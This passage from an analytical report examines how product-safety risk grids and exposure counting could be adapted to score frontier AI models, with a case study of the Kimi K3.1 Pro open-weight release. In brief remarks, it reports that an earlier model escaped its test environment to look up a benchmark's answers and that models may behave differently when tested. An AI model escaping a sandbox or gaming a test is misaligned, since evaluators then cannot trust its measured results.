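The AI system can also change, so a failure rate that developers measure may be wrong within months. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this method doesn't work for modern AI, because no one can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and further training can alter how it makes decisions. They also expect advanced systems to fail in ways their designers never considered.

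The phrase "foreseeable lifetime" is hard to apply to AI models. A ladder might last twenty years under roughly the same conditions, while a hosted model may be in service for only months. People can keep using and modifying an open-weight model indefinitely. Assessors would need to score a model for a stated period, such as the next six months, and redo the score when that period ended.

Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one attack against one set of defences. Modellers could add the responses of attackers and defenders over time, or simulate the two sides as interacting agents, but both options require more estimates. They could also keep the models simple and update them often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough resources to keep them up to date.

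### What AI risk modellers have tried

Most of the proposals adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a set of methods for estimating the chance of rare accidents in systems such as nuclear power plants. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use was a 1975 study of American reactors. Analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

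*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends the same approach for AI. Developers would collect risks from the literature and from open-ended attempts to make their models misbehave, then write out each path to harm as discrete, measurable steps. A tree improves on the EU's single chain by keeping alternative branches, so analysts can add up the probabilities of different routes to the same harm, but it still includes only the branches someone has thought of.

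Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover the possibilities more systematically. They trace paths forward from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and backward from the harms. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions at each stage. The method uses broad bands for probability, as it does for severity, and each probability band covers roughly a factor of ten. The bands allow for imprecise estimates, but they don't correct an overall probability that is wrong because the steps depend on each other.

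*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six types of risk as flowcharts without numbers, including cyber-offence and both sudden and gradual loss of control. The aim is to find points where someone could intervene. Chin treats a biological attack as fairly linear, running from a capable model to the release of a pathogen to mass casualties. For harms that arise from feedback loops or cascading failures, Chin suggests methods that examine how the parts of a system interact. Multiplying the probabilities of steps would make little sense for these harms, because they don't follow a single chain. A flowchart without numbers can't rank two models, but it may show why one of them needs a particular safeguard.

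Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals that do use numbers. In the first, analysts combine how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much damage they do. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a range of possible losses. Researchers have already applied this method to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

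The second proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. This deals directly with the problem of linked steps, and it can include defences as factors. However, it can require many estimates. A yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination of inputs. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they don't easily represent an attacker and a defender who respond to each other.

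### Where the numbers come from

Every quantitative method still needs someone to supply the probabilities, and the available evidence for them has serious weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues discuss three main sources: tests of AI models, records of past incidents, and expert judgement.

Tests can show that a model has a capability, but they don't measure how often people will use it successfully against real targets. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Incident records tend to be vague about which tools the attackers used and how much AI contributed. To estimate what AI adds, analysts also need a baseline of attacks that involved no AI, and these are getting harder to find.

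Experts can fill some of the gaps, but few people know enough about both AI and the relevant type of attack. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to play the role of experts. This is much cheaper, and recent work has found that the models' estimates can correlate closely with human estimates. But correlation isn't enough for a risk score, because two sets of estimates can rise and fall together even if one is always ten times too high, and a tenfold error often shifts the score by a whole risk level. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as the systems being assessed.

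Checking the results is even harder without past catastrophes to compare them with. Analysts can test whether a model's conclusions hold when its inputs change, or check parts of it separately, but neither method shows that the total is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions. The models might give different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

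The same could be true of ranking AI models. If an assessor overestimates every model's risk by about the same factor, the order will still be correct, though the models may all land in the wrong tier. Omitting scenarios is a more serious problem. Many current estimates leave out so many that Jackson and colleagues think they may be lower bounds, which can't show that a model is safely under a limit.

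## Counting exposure: how many people, how often and for how long

The weak ladder's 1/400 chance of breaking an ankle depends on how often its owner climbs it, but not on how many of these ladders people own. Both are forms of exposure, but safety methods account for them at different steps, and the choice of step can change which product looks most dangerous.

How often people use a product normally counts towards the probability of harm. The UK government compares a kettle with a blender that has a similar electrical fault. Suppose each use of either appliance carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal shock, and both last five years. A household that boils the kettle four times a day uses it 7,300 times, so the lifetime probability of a fatal shock is about 1 in 1,400. A household that runs the blender once a week uses it 260 times, so the probability is about 1 in 38,000. The kettle's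 risk level is therefore "serious", while the blender's is only "high".

### One appliance or ten million

The number of items in use is harder to account for. The European Commission gives the example of a household appliance with a defect that could start a fire. If each appliance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever causing a fatal fire, the risk level may be only low. But the Commission warns that with millions on the market, fatal fires are almost inevitable unless someone acts.

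Suppose the chance is one in a million and people own ten million of the appliances:

10,000,000 appliances × 1/1,000,000 = 10 fatal fires

That means about ten deaths if each fire kills one person. If the appliances fail independently, the chance of no fatal fires is about 1 in 22,000.

Individual risk is the chance of harm to one person or from one item, and population risk is the total harm expected across everyone. The two can rank products in opposite orders. Forty of the weak ladders would probably break no ankles, even though each ladder poses a serious risk. The ten million low-risk appliances would probably kill several people.

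There are good reasons to score a single item. The owner of a weak ladder is in the same danger whether the maker sold forty or four million, and a small production run shouldn't excuse a bad product. If the risk level depended on sales, the same appliance might also be rated a serious risk in Germany and a low one in Malta. But an authority that sorted its cases by risk level alone would leave the appliance until last. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, authorities include the total number of items in the alert, along with details such as the brand and barcode, but only when they have it.

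### Scoring the whole population

The British method, PRISM, uses two grids. The first gives the risk level of a single item, much like the EU's. The second adjusts that level for the number of items in use across the UK:

| Items in use | Low for one item | Medium for one item | High for one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 500,000 | Medium | High | Serious |
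| Over 100,000 | Medium | High | High |
| 100,000 or fewer | Low | Medium | High |

With more than a million in use, the Commission's appliance would move from low to high risk. That seems right, but the second grid loses information because it starts from a risk level instead of a probability. An appliance with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal fire is also low risk, so two million of them would score high too, although the expected number of fatal fires is only 0.002.

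Another problem is that the top row gives two million items the same adjustment as fifty million. If AI assessors counted users this way, the most popular models would all fall in that row, and the adjustment would not separate them.

Health Canada considers the population at two points. When deciding which cases to assess first, officials look at how available the product is on the Canadian market. At the end of an assessment, they may weigh population-level risk against individual-level risk, although the published summary of the method gives no formula for this.

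### Exposure in machinery safety

Engineers who assess industrial machines often count exposure more explicitly, probably because employers know who works at a machine and for how long. *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah, 2012) describes a 2007 international standard that divides the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Exposure includes how often workers enter the danger zone, how long they stay and how many of them need access. The standard therefore includes the number of people in the probability of harm, whereas the EU method leaves that number out of the score.

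Not all the tools that engineers use follow this division. Of the 31 that Gauthier and colleagues compared, 20 have no separate entry for exposure, so assessors have to allow for it when they estimate the overall probability. Nine use only the frequency of exposure, and two use only its duration. A worker who enters a danger zone once a day for five hours has more exposure by duration than one who enters ten times a day for a minute each, but less by frequency.

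The Fine-Kinney method instead makes exposure a factor of its own. Kinney and Wiruth (1976), in *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management*, set it out in a report for the US Naval Weapons Center, building on earlier work by Fine. The formula is

risk score = likelihood × exposure × consequence

Boplan's *How to conduct a risk assessment using the Kinney method*, a guide from a company that sells safety barriers, gives the example of a workplace accident that could cause long-term or permanent disability. Multiplying the scores for likelihood (6), exposure (3) and consequence (7) gives a risk score of 126, which is a high risk. If workers were exposed less often and the exposure score fell to 1, the risk score would fall to 42.

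Boplan considers this a weakness for severe harms, because a catastrophic injury is just as catastrophic when people rarely meet the hazard. The objection is only partly right, since fewer exposures should also mean fewer injuries. A bigger problem is that the scores aren't real quantities, so 126 can't be read as a number of injuries. Kinney and Graham (1980) score likelihood from 10, for an event that "might well be expected", down to 0.1. Their highest score is only 100 times their lowest, while the EU's probability bands run from 1 in 2 to 1 in a million.

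The kettle's probability of 1 in 1,400 already covers 7,300 uses, so an assessor who also multiplied it by a score for frequent use would count those uses twice. When exposure is scored separately, likelihood has to mean the chance of harm per exposure.

### What exposure means for an AI model

An assessor needs to count both the people who might misuse an AI model and the people or computers they could harm. Someone who falls off a ladder is usually the person who was using it, but in a cyberattack the attacker uses the model and the victims may never have heard of it. The way a developer releases a model mainly affects how many people might misuse it.

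The number of users is a weak measure of exposure by itself. Ten million students who want help with homework add almost nothing to the risk of a cyberattack, so attempts at misuse matter more. If 1 in 100,000 of those users tries to break into computers, and each makes 20 attempts a year, there will be 2,000 attempts a year. A less popular model could attract more attempts if attackers know that it rarely refuses.

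A model's tools and network access affect how far each attempt can go. The attacker has to run the code if the model only writes text, but a model with a command line and an internet connection can run it, read the error messages and try again. Developers may also misjudge how much access a model has. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that an earlier model, Kimi K3, escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

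The number of running copies limits how many targets an attacker can try at once. A company that hosts a model can cap the number of requests from each account. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately is limited only by hardware, which can be a serious limit for the largest models.

The last factor, whether the developer can withdraw access, determines how long exposure lasts. A host can close an attacker's account at any time, but exposure to a downloaded model has no clear end date.

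A simple formula keeps these factors apart from the model's ability:

successful attacks per year = people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt succeeds

The first two terms measure exposure. The third depends on the model's capability, tools and safeguards, and on the target's defences. A benchmark score measures only part of the third term, so two models with the same score can lead to very different numbers of attacks.

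### Per request, per user or per model

Before comparing scores, assessors have to agree on the unit of account, which is the thing whose risk they are scoring. For a ladder, the unit is one ladder over its lifetime, but for an AI model it could be one request, one user for a year or the whole model for a year.

Suppose each request has a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to someone's death. The average user makes 500 requests a year, and the model has two million users. On the EU's grid, the same model could get three different risk levels:

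| Unit | Probability of at least one death | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 in 100 million | Low |
| One user for a year | 1 in 200,000 | Medium |
| The whole model for a year | Over 99.99% | Serious |

All three results are correct, but they aren't comparable. If one developer scored its model per request and a competitor scored an identical model per year, the first model would seem far safer.

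Averages per user can also mislead, because the risk isn't spread evenly. Kinney and Graham contrast the tiny yearly chance of being killed by lightning with golfers who keep playing in a thunderstorm. The average includes everyone who stays indoors, so it understates the golfers' risk. Similarly, almost none of a model's users are attackers, so a low average risk per user could conceal a few people who cause nearly all the harm.

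Risk per model per year seems the most suitable unit for a tier that applies to a whole model. But developers could lower that figure by offering the same model under ten names and scoring each separately. Product regulators face a similar problem. The UK government warns that different sellers may put their own brands on the same product, and that a defect in one is likely to be in the others. An AI assessor should therefore add up the exposure from every service that runs the same weights.

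### When every copy has the same flaw

The calculation for the ten million appliances gives an average of ten fatal fires whether or not the appliances fail independently. If they fail independently, the actual number will almost always be between 3 and 20, so the average is a good guide. It would be a poor guide if one event could make all of them fail together.

A flaw in a physical product may affect every unit or only some. The UK government distinguishes faults in a product's design from faults that arise in production. In one example, small parts came loose from only one batch of products, made over several days, because the factory had been too cold for the glue to work properly. Even when every appliance has the same design flaw, the fires it causes will usually start at different times, because the appliances have different owners and different amounts of wear.

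Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so attackers can exploit the same flaw in many copies at once. Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model, and each has a 1% chance of getting past its safeguards this year. If their outcomes are independent, about 100 will succeed, almost certainly between 70 and 130.

Now suppose all 10,000 would-be attackers depend on the same jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, and there is a 1% chance that someone publishes it this year. The average is still 100 successful attackers, but there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do, perhaps within days. Defenders who could cope with 100 attacks over a year might not cope with 10,000.

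An assessor should therefore score a mass failure as a separate harm scenario, with its own severity.

Real models fall between these two cases. Their answers vary between attempts, and different hosts may add different filters, so a jailbreak won't work every time. Identical copies also have an advantage, because testers who find a flaw in one have found it in all of them. The developer can then fix every copy it hosts, although the owners of downloaded copies can ignore the fix.

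### Kimi K3.1 Pro before and after its weights came out

On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own apps and an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by 4 November, and they came out that month. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives instructions for running the model on a private server. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone take up about 2.8 terabytes. Few individuals own a machine that can run it, but companies and well-funded attackers could rent one.

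According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot tried to reduce the model's hacking ability before the release by removing cyber-related data from its training, but kept its general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. In the company's internal test, a model gets a short hint and the source code of software with a known flaw, and has to make the software run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the cyber data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. Constantin reports that the older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3%. The new model was therefore much more capable than its predecessor even after the cut.

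Unlike removing the data, which changed the model's capability, publishing the weights changed its exposure. The released model's 81% score stayed the same, so a capability threshold based on this test would put it in the same tier before and after publication. But in October, Moonshot could still limit requests or shut down the service, whereas by late November anyone with enough hardware could run the model without Moonshot's involvement.

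A fairly small increase in exposure could cancel the benefit of the data cut. If success in real attacks fell in proportion to the test score, about 12% more attempts would restore the original number of successful attacks. Real success rates may not track test scores that closely. An attacker with a private copy can also make far more than three attempts at each target, so the gap between the two versions might shrink further.

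The exposure added by the release also depends on what attackers could already download. Constantin cites a Moonshot figure of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash on the same test. On that evidence, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the release mattered more than Moonshot's benchmark implies. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI's ranges probably test longer attacks than Moonshot's benchmark does, which could explain the difference.

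Kimi and Mythos 5 have similar measured ability but very different exposure. Anthropic can add protections to a closed model like Mythos 5 or withdraw it, while people who download Kimi can remove its safeguards. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber-offence. An assessor scoring a closed model's exposure should therefore expect similar capabilities to be downloadable within months.

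Wider access also helps defenders. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If these organisations fix flaws before attackers find them, each attempt will be less likely to succeed, even as the number of attempts rises. An assessor would need data on attacks and repairs after the release to tell which effect is larger, which benchmark scores don't provide.

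## From scores to risk levels: the risk grid and its mathematical limits

This is the full risk grid in the European Commission's 2024 regulation, which Britain's method also uses for a single item:

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
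| Over 1/100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

To read the grid, the assessor picks the column for the severity and goes down to the first row whose probability the scenario exceeds. The weak ladder's 1/400 chance of a level 3 injury is under 1/100 but over 1/1,000, so its risk is serious. The weak hammer has the same severity but a probability of 1/6,000, which puts it one row lower, so its risk is high.

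Of the 32 cells, twelve are serious and eleven are low, which leaves nine for the two levels in between. The rows for 1/10 and 1/100 are identical, so a harm gets the same risk level whether its chance is 5% or 20%. From column 2 to column 4, each step to the right moves every boundary down by one row. Column 1 follows a different pattern and never reaches serious, even for a harm that is certain to happen.

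### The worst scenario sets the level

A product's risk level is that of its highest-scoring scenario, so the UK government tells assessors to start with the most severe plausible harm. If the resulting risk level is below serious, they should check whether a milder but more likely harm would score higher.

In its 2018 guidelines, the European Commission defends the worst-scenario rule mainly on the practical ground that acting on the highest risk is normally the most effective way to make a product safer. The guidelines also consider an angle grinder with exposed wires that could shock the user and a motor that could overheat and start a fire. Even if both risks are high, the Commission does not add them up to a serious risk for the whole grinder. Besides its worry about endless invented scenarios, it gives three reasons for this, and they are not equally good.

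The Commission gives three reasons for not adding up the probabilities of several risks. The first is that their combined probability is lower than their sum. That is true of independent risks, but the difference is usually tiny. For two risks of 1/1,500 each, adding them overstates the total by about one part in 3,000. The second is that neighbouring probability bands differ by a factor of ten, so it would take many scenarios to reach the next band. But it takes about ten only if they start near the bottom of a band, and two are enough near the top. The third reason is better. Assessors often round their estimates up to be safe, so adding many estimates also adds up the safety margins. The time might be better spent improving the estimate for the worst scenario.

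The second fault still matters when the authority decides what to do. The Commission suggests that one risk might justify stopping sales, while two might justify a recall.

British assessors normally use the worst hazard too, but they can combine hazards with similar scores, which are common in generally shoddy products. The UK government gives the example of a power tool with no guard over its moving parts and poor protection from live conductors. The two hazards have a 1/2,000 and a 1/3,000 chance of causing a level 3 injury, which add up to about 0.8 in 1,000. That is just below the threshold for serious risk, so the tool stays at high risk, but the assessor can call it "high risk plus" to flag the second hazard. The UK government's original spreadsheet couldn't combine hazards, but the version now in its Product Safety Database can, and it calculates the combined probability.

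Adding probabilities only makes sense for harms of the same severity. For a mixture, the assessor has to use the "plus" label, which is crude because a tool with two hazards just short of serious gets the same label as one with a high hazard and a barely medium one. Neither the EU nor the British method gives the weights needed to add harms of different severities, such as how many broken wrists are as bad as one death.

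### Cox's case against grids

The best-known critique of risk grids is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008). Cox treats risk as a quantity, usually probability multiplied by severity, and shows that a grid often can't rank hazards in the same order as that quantity. Typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

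Part of the problem is ties. If cases were spread evenly over the 32 cells of the EU grid, about 30% of pairs would get the same risk level. Ties can also hide large differences in risk, which Cox calls range compression. Under the EU grid, a product with a 1 in 9,000 chance of killing its user gets the same "serious" level as one that is almost certain to kill its user. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the oil industry journal JPT of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and J. Eric Bickel, describes a grid whose top category starts at $20 million. A $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, would get the same score as a loss of just over $20 million.

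Even when a risk grid gives two hazards different levels, it can rank them in the wrong order. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains why. If we plot severity horizontally and probability vertically, hazards with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes down to the right. Cell borders are only horizontal or vertical, so the curve must cut through some cells. A higher-rated cell can then contain points below the curve while its lower-rated neighbour contains points above it.

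Since some errors are unavoidable, Cox proposes three minimum rules for a grid:

- Every risk in the top level should be larger than every risk in the bottom level.
- A small rise in both probability and severity should not take a hazard straight from the bottom level to the top.
- Cells that cover equal risks should get the same level, at least at the two extremes.

These rules exclude most designs. A top-level cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-level cell, so a grid needs at least three levels. For a grid with three rows, three columns and three levels, only one pattern works. The left column and bottom row must be at the lowest level, the top right cell at the highest, and the remaining cells at the middle level.

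The EU grid does fairly well on these rules. None of its serious cells shares an edge with a low cell. (Cox's requirement for the left column assumes that severity goes all the way down to zero, whereas an EU level 1 injury at least needs first aid.) But it arguably breaks the second rule at one corner, where all four risk levels meet. The British guide puts a sprain at level 1 and a broken finger at level 2. Suppose a product has about a 1% chance of hurting someone's finger:

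| Chance of the injury | Sprained finger | Broken finger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | Medium | Serious |
| 0.9% | Low | High |

An assessor unsure whether the finger would sprain or break could reasonably give any of the four answers. One of them requires an EU-wide alert within days, and another might lead an authority to leave the case until last.

A frequency scale that stops too soon can also cause reversals. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), which catalogues 24 problems with grids, repeats an example of Cox's that uses an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are in the top frequency category, so the machine with the larger individual spills gets the higher rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A chatbot that slightly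 harms thousands of people a day could be underrated in the same way.

### When a coin toss would do better

Cox shows that a grid can rank hazards worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be rarer.

Suppose frequency and severity are both measured from 0 to 1, and a simple grid calls anything below 0.5 "low". The grid rates a hazard as a low risk if it is low on both scales and as a medium risk if it is low on only one. Now suppose that the frequency and severity of each hazard always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35, so the grid rates it low, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05 and is rated medium, although its risk is only 0.035. In this case, every medium risk is smaller than every low risk. Someone who used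 the grid to choose between a medium risk and a low one would always deal with the smaller risk first, while a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time.

This example rests on an artificial assumption, but frequency and severity can be negatively correlated in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, argue that this should be common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents and so make them rarer. They tested Cox's claim on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ranged from less than one in a million for HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia, to 90% for the common Epstein-Barr virus. They judged the severity of each infection themselves, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The correlation between frequency and severity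 was strongly negative, at −0.81.

The grid still put no pair of infections in the wrong order. It scored ten infections low and two medium, and both medium risks were larger than all ten low ones. It therefore separated 20 of the 66 pairs and left 46 tied. Range compression was a bigger problem, because the largest low risk was about 1,000 times the smallest.

Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only after generating four extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these scored medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, one of the real infections, scored low despite a risk of 3. So the reversal that Cox described can occur with realistic numbers, but it didn't occur among the real infections alone. Twelve cases are too few to show how often it would happen elsewhere, and the "true" risks depend on the researchers' own severity scores.

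It probably helped that each step on their grid's scales was ten times the last, while Cox's example uses even steps. The EU's probability bands are mostly tenfold too. On scales like these, a negative correlation between probability and severity tends to produce ties instead of reversed rankings. If each harm is ten times worse than the last but also ten times rarer, the EU grid usually gives them all the same risk level.

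### A reversal in the EU grid

We can check the EU grid for reversals by giving each severity level a weight and calculating an expected loss:

expected loss = probability × severity weight

Suppose each severity level is ten times worse than the last, so the weights are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A level 1 harm with a 49% chance has an expected loss of 0.49, and the grid rates it medium. A level 2 harm with a 1.1% chance has an expected loss of 0.11, less than a quarter as much, but the grid rates it serious, which is two risk levels higher.

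This reversal depends on the weights. If level 2 is at least 50 times as bad as level 1, no level 1 risk rated medium can have a larger expected loss than one rated serious. That weight is plausible, since many people would rather have 50 bruises, spread over a lifetime, than one broken wrist. The Commission may have wanted to keep minor injuries from triggering EU-wide alerts, in which case the grid works as intended.

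But no single weight removes every reversal involving level 1. To match the grid's line between low and medium, level 2 has to be exactly 100 times as bad as level 1, but the line between medium and high requires exactly 500. Whatever weight we choose, some pair comes out in the wrong order:

| Level 2 compared with level 1 | Larger expected loss, lower rating | Smaller expected loss, higher rating |
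|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | Level 1 at 49%: 0.49, medium | Level 2 at 1.1%: 0.11, serious |
| 100 times as bad | Level 1 at 49%: 0.49, medium | Level 2 at 0.11%: 0.11, high |
| 500 times as bad | Level 2 at 1 in 11,000: 0.045, low | Level 1 at 1.1%: 0.011, medium |

For the other three severity levels, the grid's risk ratings correspond to separate ranges of expected loss if each level is ten times worse than the last. With the original weights, all serious risks in columns 2 to 4 have an expected loss above 0.1, all high risks between 0.01 and 0.1, and all medium risks between 0.001 and 0.01. Cox's criticism therefore applies less to this part of the EU grid than to many others.

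That holds only if one weight can represent every harm in a level, which is a poor assumption for level 4 because it has no upper limit. If a model has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing an attack that kills 5,000 people, the grid rates the risk low, although the expected number of deaths is 0.0025. A product with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing one person is rated serious, with 0.0002 expected deaths. The low risk is more than twelve times larger than the serious one, so the grid breaks even the first of Cox's rules. This problem could arise with frontier AI models, though never with products like ladders.

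### Rewarding the wrong safeguard

Cox also argues that risk levels are a bad guide to spending money on safety. Suppose one safeguard cuts the chance of a fatal accident from 1/10 to 1/1,000, which leaves the risk level at serious. Another safeguard, for a different product, cuts the chance from 1/9,000 to 1/11,000, which lowers the risk level from serious to high. Only the second safeguard changes the risk level, but the first reduces the chance of a fatal accident by about 4,900 times as much.

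A company whose costs depend on the risk level has an incentive to choose the second kind of safeguard. Krisper describes a similar pressure in car safety, where moving a borderline system from the strictest safety class to the next can halve the development effort. If a grid set AI tiers, a developer just above a line would have a good reason to make a small change to get below it, while a developer far above the line might see little point in making a large one.

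The position of the lines is also partly arbitrary. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel widened or narrowed a grid's categories and looked at how the ranking of the same risks changed. JPT reports that a small change in the ranges could change the priorities a lot. Designers of an AI grid will have to choose these ranges without an accident record, so it would be sensible to try several and see which models change rank.

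### How people read a grid

Even a well-designed grid is no use if people misread it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks, either in a short paragraph or on a five-by-five grid. On both of the grid's scales, each level stood for a value five times greater than the one below. Participants then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced the likelihood more.

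In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a grid whose cells got bigger towards the high-risk corner, or the paragraph of text. People who used the standard grid got an average of 7.6 questions right, compared with 7.2 for the text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the grid with growing cells did significantly better than the text, with an average of 7.75, which is a very small improvement.

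The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also tested how to number the levels. Some participants saw them numbered from 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was told that each level was five times greater than the last, but the second set of numbers raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. Most of the effect remained when the researchers left out questions that had become easier because people could read the answer directly from the labels.

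The numbers seem to matter much more than the grid. A group that read plain text with the larger numbers averaged 10.9 correct answers, almost the same as the average of 11.05 for the best grid. Even with that grid, people got nearly 40% of the comparisons wrong. Training might help, and regulators have more practice than the public, but expertise doesn't always help with scales like these. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the value, compared with 93% for ordinary scales.

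The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the experiments, reports in its leaflet *Which risk should I fix?* that the UK government used a grid with cells that grow in size in its 2020 National Risk Register. The evidence for the new shape is much weaker than for the new numbers.

### What a grid is still good for

Authorities can still use risk grids despite these limits. Vatanpour and colleagues argue that filling one in can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong and how well prepared an organisation is. They object to treating the result as the decision instead of one input to it. The UK government uses a rough version of the method for triage, a quick check on whether a product needs a full assessment. Staff with little time, information or experience choose a severity and a word such as "rare" or "occasional", and its guide calls the outcome "informative but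 not definitive".

Grids suit screening because it mostly requires separating very large risks from very small ones, and the EU grid can do that for ordinary consumer products. But there is little evidence that grids improve decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing such an improvement and found none, according to JPT. Later experiments by Sutherland and colleagues tested whether people understood the information, rather than whether they made better decisions.

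The EU also uses its grid for more than screening, since a serious rating can make an alert compulsory. For frontier AI, the grid would be a poor screen because nearly every scenario would fall in the fourth column, where anything more likely than 1 in 10,000 is serious. If an assessor thought a model had even a 0.1% chance of contributing to a fatal attack, the model would be in the top level, and so would most of its competitors.

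### Repairs

One fix is to use logarithmic scales for both probability and severity. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that they better separate hazards that differ by large factors. The EU already uses them for most of its probability bands, but not explicitly for severity. It could label its severity levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, as Sutherland and colleagues' results suggest. The labels would make the weights public, so people could argue about them. They would also make it meaningful to multiply probability by severity. Krisper points out that the product of ordinary level numbers, such as 3 for probability times 2 for impact, doesn't measure anything.

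A grid can also miss a danger spread over several severity levels, a weakness for which weather forecasters have a fix. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give an example in which a warning requires at least a 10% chance of a given severity. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain triggers no warning because no category reaches 10%, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Yet an 11% chance of moderate rain, with no chance of anything worse, does trigger a warning.

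Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, would define the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster gives a probability for each, and the highest resulting warning level applies. The EU grid is less vulnerable to this problem because it sets stricter probability limits for worse harms. But an assessor still scores each scenario separately, so a product could have three scenarios just below the threshold for serious risk and still be rated only high.

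Krisper would go further and replace grids with simulations based on numerical ranges, like those that researchers have tried for AI-assisted cyberattacks. These simulations produce a curve showing the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. Taggart and Wilke's overlapping categories amount to a few points on such a curve, which may be as much detail as anyone can estimate for AI.

Suppose an assessor estimated the risk from two models over a year:

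| Deaths in a single incident | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

For that period, the EU grid would rate both models as serious risks and so couldn't distinguish between them. According to the estimates, Model A is five times more likely to kill someone, while Model B is ten times more likely to kill a thousand people. A regulator worried about catastrophes would put Model B in the stricter tier. The estimates may be badly wrong, but converting them into a risk level wouldn't make them more accurate. An authority that still needs a single level can record it alongside the estimates.

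Keeping the probabilities also lets assessors check them later. Taggart and Wilke provide scoring formulas that give forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. A weather service can use these formulas after every storm. For AI, nobody could score estimates of the chance of a thousand deaths without a record of such disasters. But assessors could add a lower threshold, such as an attack that takes a hospital offline for a day, and score their forecasts of that.

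## How closely assessors agree

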